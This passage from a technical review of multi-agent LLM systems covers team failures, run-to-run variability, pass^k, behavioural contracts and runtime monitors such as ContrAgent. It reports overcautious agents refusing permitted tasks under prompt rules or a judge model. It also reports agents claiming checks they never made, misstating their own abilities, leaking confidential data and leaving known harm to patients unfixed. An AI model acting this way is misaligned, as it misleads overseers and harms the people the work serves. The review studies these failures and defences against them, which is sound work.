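Later studies have mostly found problems with how agents check results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to investigations by three newer models. Approving a wrong result distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. With the other two models, it occurred in 43 and 50 percent of successful runs, so it doesn't always make a run fail.

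*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples of failure from forecasting. In one, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared, which shows that adding reviewers can remove a correct answer as well as a wrong one. In the other, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

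A better message format would address only a few of these problems. Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the A2A protocol with a plain relay and found no systematic change in outcomes. *Maat* (2026) instead proposes fixed checks at each handover, such as whether every required field is present and whether names match those in earlier messages. Its comparison with MAST is conceptual and doesn't show how many failures the checks would catch.

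### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also fail when every worker does what the orchestrator asked. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this with a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager divided the program into eight modules, one for each coder. The coders shared a folder but couldn't message each other.

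The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, with treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

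The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money. With the three strongest models, teams caught far fewer cases than a single agent: 59 percentage points fewer with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was five points or less.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Coders on a team were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat it as someone else's job. Managers often want coders to keep to their own modules, but here nobody was responsible for the whole program.

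To measure the effect, the researchers first estimated how much better a single agent did than a team, averaged over the models, and then adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The gap fell from 24.1 to 3.9 points, so these three behaviours account for

(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84 percent

of it. They repeated the calculation for several changes to the team.

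| Compared with the basic team | More sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety document from the manager | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points, not significant | 74% |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file in any module. The document barely affected testing and seems to have worked instead by making each coder more cautious. Having coders or dedicated reviewers check each module didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

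The 84 percent figure is probably less exact than it looks. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could still have influenced which behaviours it identified, even though it had to support every label with a quotation. The analysis also compares runs in which agents happened to behave differently. The trials of the safety lead are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the arrangement themselves.

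A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave weaker support. Teams did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents with four of the models, but only three points worse with Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task. Testing, discovering and fixing consistently accounted for part of the difference only with Opus 4.7. The safety lead and document together were again the most reliable remedy, although they only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or even from how the same team behaves on another task. The study tested only Claude models.

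### One agent for each person

In the sepsis study, all the agents worked for the same client. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that served different people who shared a limited resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that received everyone's requests, with a team of agents that each served one person and could message each other.

| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Team, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
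|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

The causes differed by setting. In the computing budget setting, many agents never acted. When teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the merge queue, teams rarely put the most valuable changes first. At the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or self-care advice when they should have moved a routine appointment.

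Missing information explained only some of the failures. Some clinic patients gave their facts over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts about the urgency by the end. In 57 percent, the agent handling the booking had them when it last acted.

A fourth setting involved group bookings and food orders in which one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94 to 99 percent of team orders and bookings, the agent that made the final commitment had the request from the start or had been sent it by another agent. But the request was in that agent's context window at the moment of commitment in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. The remaining messages were still waiting to be read. Sending a message therefore does not guarantee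 that the worker has taken it into account, even when the network works perfectly.

A rule against overriding others' choices and checking out early helped only a little, so fixing this took a change in the software. Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, then reran episodes that had failed. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1 percent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 percent of reruns with no change. Letting only a lead agent check out raised the rate to just 47.4 percent. A lead did help with the computing budget, where the teams had no one to set priorities. In teams of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator.

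At the clinic, clearer instructions alone raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. Agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. The coordinator reached 84.3 percent without these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether a team is the better arrangement.

These experiments take a lot of compute to repeat. Running all 74 scenarios once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. Running them in every arrangement takes 5.4 billion, and the messaging teams use more than 60 percent of that.

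### When a worker can stay closed

The fourth assumption holds best when a task divides cleanly and the caller can test what it gets back. A worker that searches company filings doesn't need to reveal its plan or prompts as long as it returns the figures and their source documents. Neither does a coder if a test of the finished program covers everything the client cares about. In the sepsis experiment, the manager didn't need to know how each coder worked, but someone had to run the pieces together.

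Agents seldom check each other's claims unprompted. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sources its peer had quoted. Agents' claims were checked only where the system enforced it, for example with a program that compared two sets of numbers and rejected the result if they differed. Automated tagging may have missed some exceptions, but the pattern was the same for every model tested.

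A worker's account of its abilities isn't always reliable. One agent told its peers that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. The others believed it and stopped trying. A caller that treats the worker as a black box can't discover this mistake, and an A2A card wouldn't help if it contained the same mistake.

Success on the overall task can also hide a worker's poor conduct. In a dispute over a service failure, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure, and the researchers, who judged conduct separately, gave it 4 out of 10.

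A caller needs to know some things about a worker that aren't in its result: which sources it used, what limits it was given, whether it has read the latest messages and whom it works for. The caller usually doesn't need the worker's prompts or step-by-step reasoning. If one worker is meant to check another, the caller also needs to know which models they use, since two agents built on the same model may miss the same errors.

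For the hotel booking, the Lisbon agent could send the landing time and remaining budget with its request, require the hotel chain's agent to repeat both in its report, and look up the reservation through a separate tool before accepting the task as complete. The chain could keep its agent's workings private, though the agent may still favour the chain's own rooms over a cheaper one next door.

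## How agent behaviour varies between runs, and contracts checked at run time

The fifth assumption is that a service will behave within stated bounds each time it receives the same request. Zeng and colleagues already allowed for services whose response times varied, but an LLM agent's actions and results can vary too. If two employees send it the same request for the Lisbon trip, it may call different tools for each, in a different order, and book one of them a room for the wrong night.

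### Why the same request can produce different calls

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The server then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, which many providers set to 1 by default. As T approaches 0, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 1. A single token can decide whether the agent searches for flights or hotels first. The search result is then added to the history, so one early difference can change every later call.

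Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make an agent fully repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of its additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) lists two more causes of variation at temperature 0: quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, and the routing of requests among machines. In three identical runs of a database benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome every time on 93 percent of tasks, and DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o on 78 to 79 percent. Claude's 93 percent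 includes 28 tasks that it failed every time.

Small differences in the input can also change how an agent behaves. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models five paraphrases of each task. Many of the models did noticeably worse on the paraphrases, although most still did well when the researchers made tools fail at random. The order of the tools also affects which one a model uses, since models tend to choose the first of several similar tools.

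A provider can update a model without changing its name. A company that calls a model directly can often ask for a dated version, but one that delegates to another firm's agent usually can't. According to Beheshti and colleagues, developers have no established practices for versioning agents or detecting behaviour changes after a model update.

### How much agents vary

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The tools were simulated and always gave the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other:

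similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sequence

If one run searches for flights, searches for hotels and pays, and another skips the hotel search, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments were less consistent. On average, two runs shared 69 percent of the argument values that either used at the same step, but only 52 percent on vaguely worded tasks. About 60 percent of the divergences began in the first two calls.

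Yagubyan concludes that variation in the tool sequence predicts failure and that variation in the arguments is harmless. Models completed 90.2 percent of runs correctly where their sequences were most consistent and 61.2 percent elsewhere, while the consistency of arguments was not significantly linked to success. However, sequences were less consistent on vague tasks, which may also have been harder, and that would produce the same pattern. The finding about arguments also depends on the tasks, because changing "Alice" to "alice" makes no difference when an agent searches a contact list, but changing 14 March to 15 March matters when it books a room.

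Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. The researchers scored the consistency of each task's outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Scores were low for all 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

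Benchmark averages hide most of this. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), GPT-5.4's success rate over the whole benchmark had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across three complete runs. That is what one would expect even from an erratic agent. If an agent has a 90 percent chance on each of 300 tasks, its average has a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 1.7 points,

because lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out. A user with one trip to book gets no such averaging.

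### Succeeding every time

A measure called pass^k gives the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. It comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. If p_x is the agent's chance of success on task x, and attempts are independent, then

pass^k = average over tasks of (p_x)^k.

Nobody knows p_x exactly, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. If they picked k of those n runs at random, the chance that all k succeeded would be

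C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C again counts combinations. The average of this fraction over all tasks is the estimate of pass^k. When k equals n, it is simply the share of tasks that succeeded in every run.

The shortcut of raising c/n to the power k gives too high a figure on average. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, the shortcut gives 0.9⁸ = 0.43, while the proper estimate is 9/45 = 0.20. If the true chance of success is 90 percent, the proper estimate averages exactly 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, over all possible results. The low estimates are offset by the estimate of 1 from ten successes in ten runs, which would happen 35 percent of the time.

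Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k:

| Agent | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 73% | 43% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, and the tenth never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

These are the two extremes, so an agent with a 90 percent average can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43 to 90 percent. The second agent is much easier to manage, because a company can find out which trips it gets wrong, such as those with late-night arrivals, and give them to a person.

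A related measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, but not a payment agent, which gets only one attempt.

Current agents still show large gaps between the two measures on some kinds of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, ran each task three times. On tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 as pass@3, so it passed each task either every time or never. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents passed no task all three times, and the best agent passed only 11 percent of tasks all three times. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a similar result from CAR-bench, where frontier agents passed all three trials less than half the time in the hardest category.

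Older figures from τ-bench need some caution. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Even a reliable agent can fail a task on every run if the answer key is wrong, which lowers pass^k.

### Regression tests and service-level agreements

Developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. When an ordinary test fails, it means that something changed. But if an agent passes each of 100 independent tests 95 percent of the time, it passes all of them in only 0.6 percent of runs, even when nobody has changed anything.

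Running each test a few times can miss a drop in an agent's reliability. If an agent's success rate on a task fell from 95 to 85 percent, it would still pass five runs in a row 44 percent of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that distinguishing these two rates takes about 58 runs on average with a test that stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient, and 184 with a standard fixed-size sample. The stopping rule has to be set in advance, because a team that stops when the results look good will approve bad agents too often.

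Developers also have to decide what a test should compare. In Yagubyan's study, fewer than 5 percent of the final answers matched word for word, so a test that compares their text would nearly always fail. Comparing tool calls works better, but requiring a fixed sequence is too strict, since the agent can search for either flights or hotels first. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that a test accept any of a class of valid outcomes, including a justified refusal or a handover to a person.

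Tests also have to deal with runs that never finish. *ARIA* (2026), a system in which an agent tests car infotainment software, ran six scenarios five times each, and three had the same result every time. The study attributes most of the remaining variation to runs that hit a limit before reaching a verdict. It states that completed runs never contradicted each other, but in one scenario, five attempts to switch on a Wi-Fi access point produced passes, bug reports and errors.

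The same variation complicates a service-level agreement, in which a provider promises a measurable quality of service, such as an answer within two seconds for 99.9 percent of requests. A promise to complete 95 percent of trips correctly means little without a stated mix of trips, because the success rate may be much lower for a customer whose staff mostly land after midnight. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit any certificate of reliability to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents used in testing. The certificate therefore no longer applies after a model update, and the customer may not know about the update if the model keeps its name. Promises about price are also hard to keep. Rabanser and colleagues found that the tokens and computing time used for the same task varied widely, especially on open-ended research tasks.

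Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable in a process that nobody supervises.

### From design by contract to probabilistic contracts

If a provider can't promise how an agent will behave, a program can at least check the agent's actions as it works. These checks usually start from design by contract, which the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer set out in 1992. A routine has preconditions, which the caller must meet, and postconditions, which the routine must meet in return. An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout. For a hotel booking, a precondition might be that check-out comes after check-in, a postcondition that a reservation exists for those dates, and an invariant that the hotel never has more bookings than rooms. If the precondition is false, the caller is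 at fault, but if the precondition was true and the postcondition is false, the routine is at fault.

Meyer's contracts treat any violation as a bug to fix. This is too strict for an agent that follows a rule 99 times and breaks it the next time on the same input. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, therefore divides rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly if it recovers. Invariants apply to the state of the task, and "governance" rules apply to single actions. Each kind can be hard or soft. A contract for the Lisbon trip might look like this:

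| Part of the contract | Rule for the trip |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The employee has given the dates and a budget |
| Hard invariant | Payments never total more than $1,500 |
| Soft invariant | The current plan costs at most $1,500 |
| Recovery | Ask the model to find a cheaper flight or hotel |

The direct flight and two hotel nights from the earlier example come to $1,660, which breaks the soft invariant. The monitor prompts the model for a cheaper plan. On the next step, the model finds the flight with one stop, which lowers the total to $1,420, and the agent has recovered. The hard invariant was never at risk because the agent had not paid for anything.

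To state how reliably an agent must do this, let H_t be the share of hard rules that hold at step t, and S_t the share of soft rules. An agent satisfies a contract at level (p, δ, k) over T steps if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start,

P(H_t = 1 at every step t) ≥ p, and
P(every time S_t < 1 − δ, S_t′ ≥ 1 − δ for some t′ from t to min(t + k, T)) ≥ p.

Here p is the required probability, δ is the share of soft rules that may be broken at once, and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery. With p = 0.99, δ = 0 and k = 2, at least 99 percent of trips must stay within the hard limit throughout. In at least 99 percent of trips, every plan that goes over budget must also return to budget within two steps.

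The rules depend on the figures they receive. If the agent mistakes the hotel's nightly price of $240 for the price of the whole stay, the plan with the direct flight appears to cost $1,420 and no rule is broken. The trip can also go wrong even when the contract holds. If the agent had bought the direct flight first, blocking the hotel payment would protect the budget but leave the employee with a flight and no room.

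### The value of recovery, and drift

Bhardwaj argues that recovery turns an exponential fall in reliability into a linear one. If an agent follows the rules at each step with probability q, independently of the other steps, the chance of T steps without a violation is q^T. If recovery works with probability r, the chance that every violation gets repaired is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r).

For q = 0.99, T = 100 and r = 0.95, recovery raises the chance from 37 to at least 95 percent. The exact probability is (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))^T, and the linear expression is only a lower limit for it. Recovery slows the decline by making unrepaired violations rarer, but the decline is still exponential. The calculation assumes independence, which is doubtful because an agent that has misread a hotel's price will probably go on misreading it.

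The framework also tracks behavioural drift, an agent's gradual departure from its instructions during a long session. For example, a support agent may start out formal and become careless. The drift score is a weighted sum of the share of rules currently broken and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from that of a well-behaved reference session. Bhardwaj presents it as an early warning, since the mix may change before the agent breaks any rule.

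With the default weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the warning can be weak. If payments rose from 10 to 30 percent of an agent's actions, the divergence would be about 0.05 and would add only 0.02 to the score. Breaking one of ten equally weighted rules would add 0.06. Bhardwaj also proves, for a simplified model of drift, that the average score stays below 1 if the contract corrects drift faster than it arises. The score can't exceed 1 by definition, so this result is of little use until someone sets a lower target.

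Bhardwaj tested the framework in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents with contracts met the hard rules 88 to 100 percent of the time, and recovery succeeded in 17 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The system found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that the comparison missed. But the agents in the comparison had never received the rules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of enforcing the rules from that of telling the agent about them. Also, 88 percent compliance is low for rules that an agent must never break. If the monitor finds a hard violation at any step, it records the violation and sends an alert, but the published procedure has no step that stops the action first.

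### Checking the order of calls as they happen

ContrAgent does stop the action first. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe it as a monitor between an agent and its tools. Its rules are formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G means "always", F "eventually" and U "until". For the Lisbon trip, three rules might be:

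(¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay
G (spent ≤ 1500)
G (pay → F claim)

The first forbids any payment before approval, the second caps the total, and the third requires an expense claim after a payment. Each formula corresponds to a finite state machine. Cheng and colleagues used such machines to check compositions in advance, whereas ContrAgent advances the machine one call at a time. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor adds the amount to a running total and tests the rules before the tool runs. If the payment would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the model, such as missing approval.

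No single call can break a rule about what must eventually happen, such as the third rule, because an agent that hasn't filed its expense claim could still do so later in the session. ContrAgent therefore checks such rules when the agent tries to finish, and reminds it of anything it still has to do. This would help with agents that stop too soon, a common failure in MCP-Atlas.

Xiao and colleagues tested the monitor on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Each task has an explicit procedure that permits or forbids the customer's request. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

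| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Rules in the prompt and a second model both made the agent refuse permitted tasks, and this got worse as procedures grew longer. With ten or more rules in the prompt, the agent completed 18 percent of permitted tasks. The monitor didn't depend on a strong model. With a weaker version of Gemini, prompting blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent, although the agent completed fewer permitted tasks.

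SOPBench suits this method because its procedures are already close to formal rules. When the researchers replayed recorded runs from 23 models, the same rules caught only about 75 percent of the unsafe runs. Nearly all the others went undetected because a rule was missing, not because one was misapplied. For 19 of the 23 models, the rules wrongly flagged under 1 percent of safe runs.

The monitor can also grade completed runs. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the correct final result in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the field, but on each of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Most of these violations were minor. The policies forbid writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and 97 to 99 percent of the successful runs broke this rule. With that rule excluded from grading, the share of tasks with four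 correct and compliant attempts was 59, 26 and 19 percent in the three fields. In the last two fields, correct results therefore often came from incorrect procedures, which pass^k can't detect when it measures only the outcome.

ContrAgent supports a narrower form of the fifth assumption. It can keep an agent's calls within stated bounds, and it always reaches the same verdict on the same trace, but it can't ensure that two employees with the same request will get equally good trips.

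### Three proposals for managing agents

Researchers disagree about what to build around checks like these. Beheshti and colleagues want developers to return to service engineering. They compare today's agents to distributed software before service-oriented architecture, with impressive capabilities but little discipline, and they call MCP and A2A "scaffolds, not foundations". They propose delegation contracts that state which goals an agent accepts, how uncertain its results are and how the client can withdraw the agent's authority. Providers would certify agents, version their models and watch for drift.

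*MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does something close to part of this. Developers declare every agent, tool and permitted delegation in a versioned file, and the system rejects anything undeclared. In one example, a trip planner, a moderator delegates to three specialists and a separate file sets the budget rules, so a company can tighten the budget without changing the agents' logic.

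Deng and colleagues think the old concept of a service no longer fits, and redefine a service as an autonomous entity with delegated goals, a memory and controls on its behaviour. A description of the hotel chain's agent would then include what it remembers about guests, for how long, and who can see those memories. An agent with a memory may correctly give a different answer to the same request next month, so a client would have to judge its behaviour against the goal and the agent's current state. The fifth assumption would therefore need a new definition of "the same request".

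The two proposals overlap heavily. Both include contracts, monitoring and audit records. Schahram Dustdar and Albert Zomaya co-wrote both papers, and Beheshti and colleagues call the two works complementary. Deng and colleagues cite Bhardwaj's contracts as a partial example of what they propose.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. Their example is a care robot that takes water to patients. The first layer checks the robot's plan against instructions and policy before the robot observes anything. The second checks whether current conditions permit the plan, such as whether a room is closed for a procedure. The third monitors speed and force as the robot moves. Each layer has a probabilistic contract, and each layer's guarantee is the next layer's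 assumption. If each guarantee holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 1 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.97, whether or not their failures are independent.

Bensalem and colleagues argue for separate layers because some facts become available only later in the task. On the Lisbon trip, for example, the agent should check a fare again just before it pays. But this shows only that checks must happen at several points, not that they need separate layers. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could reproduce the three stages internally, though they consider this the same structure. ContrAgent already checks every call with one monitor. The third layer is also of little use for an agent that doesn't move machinery. The proposal also has unsolved problems, including how to estimate the probabilities when an agent's runs aren't independent and its behaviour drifts.

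### Requirements that no rule can check

All of these proposals need someone to write down the requirements, many of which are hard to express as rules. A program can check that a hotel is within a kilometre of the conference centre, but it can't check from the tool calls whether the hotel is suitable for a tired employee with a talk to give. For τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a program could check from the tools' names, arguments and order, and left out those that needed facts from the company's database. On a separate test of 571 recorded conversations, ContrAgent found 87 percent of the unsafe ones. Whether the ones it missed were unsafe depended on the meaning of what was said or done.

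Bhardwaj's soft rules can cover qualities such as a professional tone, but in practice another language model has to score the tone, and its scores may vary between runs, just as the agent's behaviour does. A cautious judge can also block a lot of legitimate work, as the second model on SOPBench did when it stopped three quarters of it.

Other requirements could be written as rules, but nobody thinks of them in time. For example, "If the flight lands before 6 a.m., book the room from the night before" is easy to check, but most companies would write it only after an employee had landed early and had no room.

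The objection therefore shows that a contract cannot specify everything an agent should do. It is much weaker against contracts for spending, approvals and the order of steps, where the rules are simple and mistakes are serious. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose combining such rules with human judgement. Their system compares each action with the agent's permissions, its owner's rules and the website's description of what the action does. It then applies the strictest verdict, and one possible verdict is to ask a person. For qualities that no rule can express, a company can still measure how often the agent succeeds over repeated runs, with people judging a sample of the results.

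Even a correct rule protects only the calls that are checked against it. Microsoft describes a banking agent with a tested authorisation check for deposit accounts. When the bank added a new type of deposit account, the check covered it automatically. But the bank had later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records as separate services, and none of them called the check.

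## Why component reliabilities cannot simply be multiplied

If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, multiplying their reliabilities gives a chance of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, that all ten succeed. Zeng and colleagues used products like this to compare travel plans, and people often use the same calculation to argue against giving agents long tasks. The calculation relies on the sixth assumption, that components fail independently.

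The exact rule for n steps needs no such assumption. If S_i is the event that step i succeeds, then

P(all succeed) = P(S_1) · P(S_2 | S_1) · ... · P(S_n | S_1, ..., S_{n−1}).

The probability that every step of a task succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Replacing these chances with the steps' overall success rates is correct only if success at earlier steps doesn't affect the chance of success at the next one. The calculation also assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail, but an agent that searches for the wrong date can notice the mistake and search again.

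### Repaired and unnoticed errors

An agent that repaired half of its errors would complete all ten steps 78 percent of the time instead of 60 percent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of repair with a run that picks up an error with probability 0.03 at each step. A run that contains an error fails permanently with probability 0.05 per step, unless the agent repairs the error first. Without repairs, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent repairs an existing error with probability 0.25 per step, about 60 percent survive. The per-step probabilities are invented, but the example shows how much a run's survival depends on whether the agent finds its mistakes.

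Agents find mistakes much more easily when a tool returns an error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected building site, but did worse when nothing prompted them to prepare for a later stage. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined computer tasks of more than 60 steps. Wrong decisions that triggered no error message spread for a median of 17 steps, and 60 percent of them became apparent only at the last step. Booking a hotel room for the wrong night is this kind of mistake, because the booking tool returns a normal confirmation.

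The evidence agents need to repair an error is often available. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and used a Claude model to label the errors. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the task failed, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. The study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents repair their errors in general.

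An error can also make the next one more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an older GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. Some of that difference may come from harder tasks, which would cause both the first failure and the later ones, but in either case the steps aren't independent.

### The product tested on long chains

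*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on short jobs on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and fetching a reading, and then on chains of up to 20 of these jobs. The models passed 92.9 percent of the single jobs. For chains of two, the product of the single-job rates and the observed success rate were both about 84 percent. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4 percent and the observed rate was 74.4 percent.

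These figures exclude two simulated services where no model completed the longest chain, possibly because the instructions omitted something the grader checked. Including those services lowers the observed rate to 60.9 percent.

Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final job and the earlier results that the chain depended on. Successful runs made a median of 14 tool calls for 20 jobs, so the agents evidently didn't do every job separately. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that handles a service's early jobs tends to handle its later ones, but they don't measure how much of the gap this explains.

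The failures suggest that errors didn't simply accumulate at a steady rate. In 77 percent of the failed runs, the agent had made all the required changes and went wrong only in its final answer. Two of the nine services accounted for nearly all of these runs. A longer chain therefore seems more likely to include a particular job the agent can't do, while the other jobs add little risk.

### Two agents that fail together

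In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested independence between agents by running 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the results. The missions were retail and finance jobs, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code, not a model, checked whether each agent had met its contract.

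The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B, a small open model. The second ran on the same model, another Mistral model, or a Google model. In the table, overlap is the number of missions both agents failed divided by the number at least one failed.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
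| Ministral 8B | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

Overlap was lowest with Ministral, but mainly because Ministral is a weaker model and failed many missions alone. A fairer comparison is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of the second agent failing when the first has failed by the odds of it failing when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 784 for two copies of one model, 131 for the two Mistral models and 107 for the Mistral and Google models. Using a different model reduced the association considerably, but the gap between 131 and 107 could easily be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues had expected a change of vendor to help further, but report that it didn't. They decided to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data, but the measure they had registered was also significantly lower with the Google model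 than with two copies of the same model.

In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received bad work from the first. This can't fully explain why agents fail together, because the failures of two copies of Mistral Small that never saw each other's output still overlapped by 83 to 85 percent. Some of the missions were probably too hard for any small model, which would also explain why agents with different models failed together so often.

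The 90 percent figure shouldn't be applied to leading models. The agents tested failed more than a third of their missions, could write only 160 tokens per answer, and worked in only two fields. Replacing an agent's model also changed its ability. In a smaller test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, Grok failed 33 of 1,901 missions. The Mistral agent that received its work failed the same 33 and another 80, for an overlap of 29 percent. The failures were still far from independent, but the two failure rates differed too much for a high overlap to be possible.

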